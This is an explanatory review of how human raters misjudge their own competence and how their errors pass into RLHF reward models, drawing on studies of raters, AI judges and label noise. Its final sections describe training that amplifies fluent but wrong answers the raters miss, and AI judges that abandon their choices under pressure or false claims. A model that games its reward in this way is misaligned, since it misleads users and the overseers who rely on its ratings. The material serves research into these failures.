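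Feedback could do harm if it tells raters only whether they agreed with the majority. If most raters choose a fluent but wrong answer, a rater who picked the correct one will be told that she disagreed. She may conclude that she was wrong and start choosing fluent answers too. She will then agree with the others more often and feel more confident, like the physician whose patients kept developing typhoid.

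People learn little even from accurate feedback if they rarely get it. If a developer gives a rater the correct answer for one pair in twenty, the rater will have seen only ten answers after 200 comparisons. If she is right 70 percent of the time, she could easily have been right on anywhere from five to nine of those ten. Perhaps one or two of them will be about medicines, which is far too few for her to find out whether she judges those questions badly.

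## Self-assessment when people work with AI

People who solve a problem themselves usually get some warning when they are doing badly. They run into dead ends, reread the question and change their minds, so they can lower their estimate of how well they are doing. Someone who pastes the question into a chatbot gets a finished answer within seconds, and it may read just as well when it is wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers weaken the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their work, especially for novices.

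Fluency can mislead people even when no AI is involved. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Koriat and Bjork that found strong overconfidence when material felt fluent. Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes similar results with AI, from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

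A person who uses AI has to judge both how well she did with help and how well she would have done alone. A good answer is some evidence of her performance with help, but very little evidence of how she would have done without it. If the AI does most of the work, she probably has a weaker sense of whether each answer was right. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths's model implies that her estimate will then depend more on her expectations, including what she expects of the AI.

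### Logic problems with a chatbot

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people the twenty law school admission problems that Jansen and colleagues had used. A journal published the work in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. All 246 people in the first study used ChatGPT, while in the second 245 used it and 207 worked alone. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* mentions some 500 participants across two experiments, half of them using AI, but that figure matches only the number recruited for the second study.

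| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers, out of 100 | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers, out of 100 | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| Chance of being surer of a right answer than of a wrong one | 62% | 62% | 61% |

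In the second study, people who used AI scored 3.6 points higher than those who worked alone, but both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. Metacognitive sensitivity (last row) was low in both groups (chance is 50 percent), so AI did not noticeably change it either.

The first study had no group working alone, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with Jansen and colleagues' sample, who had overestimated their scores by only 1.4 questions. That comparison makes AI look worse than the second study does. The second study's own comparison group is a better guide, though imperfect. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work alone and only 5 of the 250 recruited to use AI, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the remaining groups may differ in how carefully they worked.

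In the first study, much of the error seems to have come from overrating the chatbot. Participants guessed on average that ChatGPT alone would solve 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. They overrated the chatbot by about four problems and their joint score with it by about three and a half. A few people must have entered impossible guesses above 20, but the average guess is about the same in the groups where nobody seems to have done so. By the researchers' count, 59 percent of participants relied heavily on the AI, copying in the questions without examining its answers critically, so asking them to estimate their own scores was close to asking them how good ChatGPT is.

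#### Whether the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. But in the first study, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves most. They averaged 10.8 right and guessed 15.3, while the top group all got 16 right and guessed 17.7 on average. The claim rests on a model with two equations:

actual share right = Φ(θ)

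estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here θ is a person's skill, and Φ converts it into a proportion using the bell curve. The bias b raises everyone's estimate, and a σ above 1 pulls estimates closer together. The researchers count the effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1. With AI, σ was 1.01 in the first study and 1.13 in the second, neither clearly different from 1. Without AI, it was 1.78 for Jansen and colleagues' sample and 1.53 for the second study's comparison group.

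Even when σ is 1, the weakest people in this model can overestimate themselves most. With the second study's bias of 0.63, someone who gets 8 of 20 questions right would estimate 12.9, which is 4.9 too high. Someone who gets 16 right would estimate 18.6, which is only 2.6 too high, partly because there is less room at the top of the scale. The model gives everyone in a group the same σ, so it can't show whether weak performers have less insight than strong ones.

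AI also made people's scores more alike. In the second study, the standard deviation of scores was 2.4 with AI and 3.6 without. When the weakest and strongest performers have closer scores, the errors in their estimates of those scores are usually closer too. For each extra question a person got right, their estimate rose by about 0.44 with AI and 0.29 without (calculated from the reported correlations and standard deviations). That difference is small enough to be chance, so the pattern may have weakened without any change in how well people judged their own performance.

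#### AI literacy and payment

In the two studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI scored no better but overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of .21 and .20. Because participants rated their own understanding, the correlations may arise because people who overrate their knowledge of AI also overrate their scores. They do not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

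In the second study, the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates. People using AI still overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, compared with 3.5 in the first study, which had no such bonus. Both groups in the second study got the offer, so the effect of the money can't be isolated. But Ehrlinger and colleagues also failed to improve people's estimates with cash prizes, which suggests that money doesn't make them more accurate.

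A larger experiment found no overestimation. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, the group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 of a question, and the group with ordinary AI assistance by 0.53. The experiment's five groups did not differ significantly in these errors or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

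### Rejecting good advice

Someone who overrates her own judgment might also ignore an AI that is better than she is. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people and multiple-choice logic questions. Each person chose an answer alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. There were two batches of six questions, and the AI gave correct advice on four in each. After each batch, people estimated how many of their final answers were right. These are the averages for the first batch:

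| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it exactly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. But rejecting good advice can also make someone count as an overestimator, because it lowers their score. Suppose two people each think they got four questions right. One accepts a correct suggestion and scores four, and the other rejects it and scores three. Only the second counts as overestimating their performance.

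In the last row, the overestimators were the least likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, which is the opposite of what you would expect from people who trust themselves too much. This figure is rough because the batch had only two misleading suggestions. It may only reflect that people who made more wrong final choices, in either direction, were more likely to end up in this group.

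Measuring self-confidence independently of the score avoids the problem. In an earlier study by Schaffer and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task said they trusted an AI assistant more but relied on it less. In later work by Ma and colleagues, summarized by Koch, people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally. These results support a link between self-assessment and the use of advice, though it may be smaller than the table suggests.

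#### The tutorial

Between the two batches, about half the participants got a tutorial of four questions. If they chose wrongly, it showed them the correct answer and explained why it was right and theirs was wrong. The AI's advice was misleading on two of the four questions, so these participants could also see that the AI made mistakes. The other participants answered the same questions without feedback.

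Among the 87 people who misjudged their scores in the first batch and then took the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He et al. treat this as an improvement in self-assessment, but they compared these people only with their own earlier results, not with the group that got no feedback. These people were selected for their errors, so regression to the mean could explain some or all of the change.

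Accuracy changed in a similar way. The overestimators improved from 46 percent correct to 51 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. The underestimators fell from 73 percent to 55 percent, and the researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made them feel superior to the AI. But regression to the mean could have contributed here too, since both groups moved towards the overall average of 57 percent.

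The comparison between people who did and did not get the tutorial is more reliable. In the second batch, He and colleagues found no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or on how well people used the AI's advice. Highlighting the phrases that had most influenced the AI made no significant difference either. The tutorial's four questions may be too few to teach people much, and a longer tutorial might work better.

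### Programmers who thought they were faster

AI can also make people misjudge how quickly they work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial involved 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

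Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when the researchers allowed AI. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction. Economists predicted 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

The programmers recorded their own times, so they had much of the information they needed to notice the slowdown. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times for the same task. If AI made the work feel easier, they may have mistaken less effort for less time, though we can't tell from their estimates alone.

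The slowdown itself is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes a later experiment, which began in August 2025 with a larger group and the latest tools. Programmers who returned for it took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

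METR does not consider these figures reliable. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) explains that programmers depended on AI so much that they would not work without it, even for a study. He warns against treating 18 percent as a proven gain. If people leave out the tasks where AI helps them most, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed programmers up, and the true gain could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the experiment.

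Some programmers report very large gains, but METR cautions that such estimates can be quite unreliable. The 2025 trial is still good evidence of this, even though the tools have improved. A programmer could now be right that AI makes her faster but badly wrong about how much.

### Whether output, skill and confidence come apart

Koch argues that AI does not simply strengthen the Dunning–Kruger effect. He proposes instead that it separates things that usually go together, which he calls "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling". His proposal has three parts:

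1. The quality of people's work improves much more than their understanding.
2. People's opinion of their own ability rises with the quality of the work.
3. Their calibration gets worse or fails to improve.

The first part has the best support. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, some of whom could use a tutor based on GPT-4 while practising. Students with a plain version did 48 percent better during practice, but 17 percent worse than the control group on a later test without AI. Another version, which made students explain their reasoning before it revealed answers, greatly reduced the harm, so the harm depends on how people use AI. The experiment does not show that students came to think more highly of themselves.

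The second part is mostly conjecture, and some data from Fernandes and colleagues count against it. Before starting, participants in their first study thought, on average, that they would solve 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI. After working through all 20 with AI, they thought they would have solved 11.61 without it. If they had mistaken the AI's work for their own ability, the second estimate should have been higher. Both estimates were probably too high, since people who worked alone in the second study solved only 9.71, but using AI did not raise them further. Months of regular use might have a different effect from one session.

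Koch also cites an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback reduced it without removing it. The AI's stated confidence caused this change in how sure people felt, not the quality of the work they had produced with it.

For the third part, Koch relies mainly on the overestimates that Fernandes and colleagues found. In his illustration of their results, the gap between scores and estimates grows when people use AI, but he leaves out that people who worked without AI overestimated by just as much. The evidence fits the weaker version of his claim, that calibration doesn't improve when performance does.

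Koch presents the proposal as a working model and suggests ways to test it. He predicts, for example, that explanations that merely sound fluent will raise people's confidence more than they improve their calibration, while explanations that show where a person's reasoning differs from the AI's will help them judge themselves. But he allows that AI might make people overconfident or underconfident, depending on where their confidence comes from. Researchers would need to measure that source before they see the results, because otherwise they could make the model fit almost any result.

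### Raters who use AI tools

The people in these experiments were not comparing AI answers to produce training data, so applying the results to raters is again an inference. Suppose the woman with the two medicines asks a chatbot whether they are safe together. If she accepts its reply, she will be roughly as accurate on such questions as the chatbot is, and her confidence will mostly reflect her opinion of the chatbot. She might have hesitated on her own and sent the pair to a pharmacist, but with the reply in hand she may feel sure enough not to. The same could happen if the developer gives her the AI's opinion, for example as a written critique.

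A rater who consults a chatbot may make better choices on average if the chatbot knows more than she does. But raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. If three raters work independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If all three copy a chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 70 percent of the time, and they will agree on every pair. A developer who takes agreement as a sign of quality would trust the copied labels more, even though they are less accurate.

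The raters' confidence would not help the developer much. The AI users in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues got 67 percent of the problems right. If their confidence follows a bell curve, keeping only the more confident half of their answers would raise this to roughly 74 percent.

A developer could use the procedure from He and colleagues and have raters record their own choice before they see the AI's. On pairs with known correct answers, this would show whether a rater abandons correct choices when the AI disagrees or keeps wrong ones. These two errors call for different training. The procedure would also preserve the rater's independent judgment, which is lost if she asks the AI first.

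Telling raters to trust themselves less could backfire, because a rater who thinks her own judgment is worthless has little reason to check the chatbot's answers. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who use AI at work. Those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported evaluating its output more actively. These are self-reports, and confidence may not have caused the extra effort.

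Raters may also be wrong about whether the tool saves time. A developer can check by allowing it on a random selection of pairs and comparing how long raters take with and without it. If she only asks the raters, they might sincerely report a saving when they took longer, as the programmers did in 2025.

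## How raters' errors enter the reward model

The usual comparison record doesn't include how sure the rater was, so her opinion of her own competence can affect the reward model only by changing what she does. It can do so in at least four ways:

1. She judges a pair that she should have skipped.
2. She reports a stronger preference than she has grounds for.
3. She stops checking too early.
4. She relies on an answer's tone because she doesn't realize that she can't judge its content.

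Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, so it shows that these things could happen when people rate AI answers, but not how often they do.

### From self-assessment to label

A rater can skip a pair only if she recognizes that she can't judge it and the developer lets her skip it. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report that contractors rating Google's Gemini model were no longer allowed to skip prompts outside their expertise. They had previously been instructed to skip such prompts, but under the new guidelines they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the subject. One contractor replied that he thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better.

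*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation that interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. One had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was no expert. Another had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he said he had "no knowledge" of. Both knew they lacked expertise but couldn't act on it. Google says that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. If so, the raters' errors distort Google's measurements rather than a reward model.

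Some developers also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. Suppose a developer treats "slightly better" as a 60 percent preference and "much better" as a 95 percent preference. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns differences in reward into probabilities, then gives a reward difference of 0.4 for "slightly better" and 2.9 for "much better". A rater who guesses and says "much better" therefore trains the reward model toward a difference about seven times as large as a rater who guesses and says "slightly better" does.

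Confident people seem to use the ends of a scale more. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), people who were more confident in their ratings of news articles also gave more extreme ratings, with correlations of .42 to .45. These ratings may still be accurate, since a blatantly biased article justifies both an extreme rating and high confidence.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) moves labels one level up or down, with equal probability, to simulate raters who misjudge how strong their preferences are. These errors partly cancel out because they go in both directions. If a rater always overstates her preferences, every label moves in the same direction, and collecting more of her labels would not correct that.

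People generally look for more information when they feel unsure. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* reports a colour-judgment experiment in which participants chose to see the evidence again more often when they were less confident, even after allowing for their accuracy and speed. People follow their confidence even when it is a poor guide to their accuracy. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes a French study in which people judged whether news headlines were true. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, but they were more willing to pay for a fact-check when they felt less confident.

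A little knowledge may discourage people from checking. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, researchers gave some people brief knowledge for a diagnosis task. Their rate of asking for more information was about 15 percentage points lower than that of people with no such knowledge, and about 22 points lower than that of people with longer preparation. The rater who has just read a fluent account of how the liver breaks down two drugs may be in a similar position.

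Checking helps more when raters doubt the pairs they got wrong. Ines and Paul, the raters in the earlier example of metacognitive sensitivity, each got 30 of 100 pairs wrong and felt unsure about 40. If they looked up those 40 and corrected every mistake they found, Ines would have 13 errors left and Paul 18. A rater who felt sure of everything would look up nothing and keep all 30 errors.

Raters may also stop early because they have too little time. One rater interviewed by the Guardian had her limit cut from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words or more. People in a hurry are likely to rely on what they can see at a glance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators reported being overwhelmed by the work and relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which could hide factual errors.

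*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people who evaluated arguments were about equally confident whether or not the text contained a fallacy.

### What random errors do

Suppose answer A deserves a reward 2 points higher than answer B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 88 percent of careful raters would choose A. Now suppose that raters misclick or lose concentration, and so swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random 20 percent of labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) calls these errors label flips.

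The share of labels that favor A is now

(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the share without flips and f is the flip rate. Here it is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73 percent. To recover the difference in reward, the reward model in effect takes the natural logarithm of the odds, log(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1. The flips have halved the difference, but A still comes out ahead.

| True difference | Prefer A without flips | Prefer A with 20% flipped | Recovered difference |
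|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Flipped labels shrink large reward differences the most. Even if A were infinitely better, 20 percent of the labels would favor B, so the recovered difference could not exceed 1.39. The reward model still ranks A and B in the right order at any flip rate below 50 percent.

Someone who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The correction subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2f, where f is the flip rate. In the example, (0.73 − 0.2) / 0.6 recovers the original 88 percent. At a flip rate of 50 percent, the labels contain no information and the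 divisor is zero.

The correction also magnifies chance variation in the labels. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped, a developer would need about five times as many to estimate the 88 percent as precisely as with no flips. According to the book, most real flip rates are between 5 and 20 percent.

These calculations assume many labels for the same pair. Developers often collect only one, but the reward model pools information across similar pairs, so random errors still mostly cancel out. Individual mistakes are hard to find, though, especially between answers of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label looks as plausible as a right one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes from its simulations that no method can undo flipped labels on close calls.

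### What shared errors do

Suppose A is correct but 60 percent of raters prefer B because its account of the liver is fluent. The estimated reward difference is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, in favor of the wrong answer. More labels make the estimate more certain but do not make the gap larger. With 100 labels, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.8 in B's favor. With 1,000 it runs from 0.28 to 0.53, and with 10,000 from 0.37 to 0.45.

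A majority vote has the same problem. The table shows how often the majority is right when the raters judge independently.

| Number of raters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Taking the majority vote of nine independent raters makes the result considerably more accurate than a single rater if each is slightly better than chance, but considerably less accurate if each is slightly worse. A developer can't tell which is the case from how often the raters agree. When two raters choose independently between two answers, they agree 52 percent of the time whether each is right 60 percent of the time or 40 percent.

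Raters don't always judge independently. One of the Guardian's interviewees said that when two raters disagreed, they had to meet and agree on an answer, and that in practice the more domineering one bullied the other into changing theirs. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this work, told the newspaper that discussion can improve accuracy but may favor people with more motivation or cultural standing. If the most confident rater usually wins, her overconfidence affects other people's labels as well as her own.

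Correcting for random flips can make a shared error worse. If the developer assumes that 20 percent of the labels in the medicines example are random flips, the correction turns the 60 percent preference for the wrong answer into 67 percent and raises its lead from 0.41 to 0.69. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for a different noise-correcting method. When the researchers flipped 20 percent or more of the labels to favor shorter answers, that method did worse than ordinary DPO, which makes no correction.

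A shared error can also spread beyond the questions where raters made it. If raters often choose a fluent answer over a correct one, the reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding fluency, and it may then do so on questions no rater has seen. How much this distorts the rewards depends on the data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated errors tied to a feature unrelated to quality. When the answers' features followed a bell curve, these errors distorted the direction of the learned preference no more than randomly flipped choices did.

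### Secretly swapped choices

Raters might catch some of their mistakes if they kept track of what they had chosen and why. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a technique from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the best-known earlier experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of the swaps.

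Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant chose the better answer in each of 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed the participant one answer alone on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked for their reasons. On four of those pages, it was the answer the participant had rejected.

Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent). One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

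But many of the people who didn't report a swap had not simply accepted it. Wu sorted the written reasons by which answer they described:

| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

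Only 42 of the 200 responses clearly defended an answer the person had rejected. Some people may have written their reasons from memory without reading the page closely. Nine participants reported no swaps at the time but described the trick in a later questionnaire. Wu used language models to sort the responses, with a manual check of the categories in the table.

The 91 percent therefore measures how often people failed to object. Wu gives a 95 percent interval of 86 to 94 percent, which is a little too narrow because it treats the 200 swaps as independent, though the 18 reports came from eleven people.

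The experiment shows that participants monitored their own choices poorly, which is different from overestimating their skill. Wu did not ask them how sure they were or how many pairs they thought they had judged well. A modest rater might miss a swap because both answers seemed mediocre, while an overconfident rater with strong opinions might notice it at once.

The 91 percent figure also doesn't mean that any labels are wrong, because in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers and the platform stores the original choice. Wu worries that preferences people can't keep track of may be unstable, so that a slightly different presentation would have produced different labels. That is plausible, but testing it would require asking the same people to judge the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

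#### AI judges

Wu then tested whether AI judges would do better, using fifteen language models and 200 pairs. Each model chose an answer and explained why, then received a calm message saying it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time.

The models could still read their earlier reply during this test, so they only had to compare it with the message. When Wu limited that reply to a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time.

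Open pressure was much more effective than false claims at changing the models' choices. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91 percent of the time. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. The models included small or older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so the rates may not hold for newer judges. A developer can also avoid the problem by not challenging the judge's choices.

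#### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset after randomly swapping some of the labels. The smaller model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the larger had 2 billion. Wu measured each model's accuracy, which is how often it ranked the two answers in a test pair the same way as the dataset's labels, and its reward margin, which is how much higher, on average, it scored the answer labeled as better.

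The margin fell by half when Wu had swapped about 16 percent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked in the opposite order from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

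This roughly matches the earlier calculation, in which flipping 20 percent of labels halved a difference of 2 without changing its sign. Accuracy depends only on the sign, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice that one label in ten was wrong. Wu found that statistical tests could detect that much corruption, but the tests require several trained models or a clean one for comparison, which developers seldom have.

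The last column suggests that the models changed more than their accuracy did. At 10 percent corruption, the rankings of about 6 percent of the test pairs went from matching the labels to not matching them, and about 5 percent went the other way, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Some rankings would probably change between any two training runs, even with the same labels.

Wu added the swaps to data that already contained mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63 percent of pairs, and Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels on 56 percent. Wu estimates from the 63 percent figure that 10 to 15 percent of the original labels were noise. If researchers and raters made independent errors at the same rate, 63 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 25 percent, though some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste.

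Noise also gave surface features more influence. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from .16 with the original labels to .29 when 30 percent were swapped. With 50 percent swapped, the labels carried no information, but the smaller model still tended to score longer answers higher.

Wu also compared swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins to swapping the 30 percent with the largest. Swapping the close calls nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clear cases left most of it intact. Wu considers this worrying because people are probably least able to track their preferences on close calls. But raters who guess on close calls get about half of them wrong, and Wu reversed all of them, so the experiment better represents a misconception that everyone shares than simple uncertainty.

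Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew. Any reward model's highest score can't fall as more answers are added, so a developer can't use those scores to check whether the answers are improving.

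The paper is a single-author preprint. It used a small sample of people, and its reward models were much smaller than the ones companies use. The larger of the two models tolerated more corruption, so a company's model might tolerate even more.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Swapping labels at random leaves out the reasons raters choose wrongly. One possible reason is that confident writing sounds true. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence for this. First, one group of people rated the overall quality of AI outputs from 1 to 5, and another group marked specific kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

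The people who marked errors also had trouble separating one fault from another. Some of the outputs they saw answered a completely different prompt. They correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer that influences their other judgments.

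To test the effect of tone, researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They then checked a sample of the outputs themselves, because a change of tone might also change how many errors an answer contains. The paid raters generally missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious.

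Across all outputs, assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68. Separate groups of people rated the two, so the correlation can't come from one person basing both ratings on a single impression. But it doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher quality ratings, because better answers may deserve a more assertive tone. The comparison with the authors' error counts is stronger evidence, though the authors knew what they were testing and could see each answer's tone.

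Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, qualify this finding. They searched four preference datasets for phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and phrases of doubt, such as "I think". If raters liked confidence, phrases of certainty should have been more common in the answers they chose than in the ones they rejected.

| | In chosen answers | In rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
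| Phrases of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Phrases of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Phrases of certainty and phrases of doubt were both slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters most preferred answers with neither kind of phrase, then answers that expressed certainty, then answers that expressed doubt. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favor of certainty. They did not check which answers were correct, and answers that hedge may be worse, so part of this apparent bias may be justified.

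The two papers are easier to reconcile if a plain statement already sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues tested this by showing 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90 percent of the time, whether it claimed to be certain or made a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

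Reward models also penalize expressions of doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they tend to give higher rewards to answers that end with a high confidence score. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including some of the best available. All five scored a wrong answer significantly higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", though the researchers argue that the hedged version should earn more. Adding the same hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6 percent.

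Raters' errors may not explain all of a reward model's biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people and found that the models preferred jargon and vague statements more strongly than the people did. A reward model can exaggerate a weak tendency in its data. Developers can also create a bias while trying to remove one. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalized correct answers for being long, after developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

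AI judges can also prefer confident wording. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), AI reviewers scored versions of the same research papers that differed only in style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models significantly preferred the confident versions whether or not the English sounded native, while GPT-5.5 did so only when it sounded native. If a developer replaced the rater with one of these models, the model might still prefer the fluent answer about the liver.

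## What training does with errors raters cannot see

A rater who misses one kind of mistake does little harm if the model seldom makes it. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, and answers containing a mistake that raters miss can score well. The model may then make that mistake much more often, even though the raters judge as they did before.

Suppose a model gives three types of answer to questions about medicines. The raters catch obvious errors but miss errors in fluent answers, and the reward model has learned to score answers as the raters do.

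| | True value | Rated value | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 60% |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Wrong but fluent | 0 | 3 | 5% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what training would produce if it worked perfectly:

new share = old share × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimization, and Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 100 percent. A low β means a heavy penalty for drifting from the original model.

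| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 77% | 61% | 18% |
| Obviously wrong | 35% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Wrong but fluent | 5% | 17% | 38% | 82% |
| Average rated value | 1.35 | 2.05 | 2.37 | 2.82 |

Weak optimization helps because it removes obvious errors. Stronger optimization replaces correct answers with fluent wrong ones, while the average rated value keeps rising. A developer who checked the reward model beforehand might see no problem, since correct answers score 2 on average and wrong ones only 0.375. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh a difference in averages when optimization is strong.

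At the first step, β = 1, the model is more accurate than before training, but about three-quarters of its wrong answers are fluent, up from one in eight. Suppose a rater checks answers one at a time and knows from experience that she catches seven out of eight wrong ones. After training, she would catch about one in four. She would be overconfident even though her skill had not changed, because she estimated her accuracy by checking answers from an earlier version of the model.

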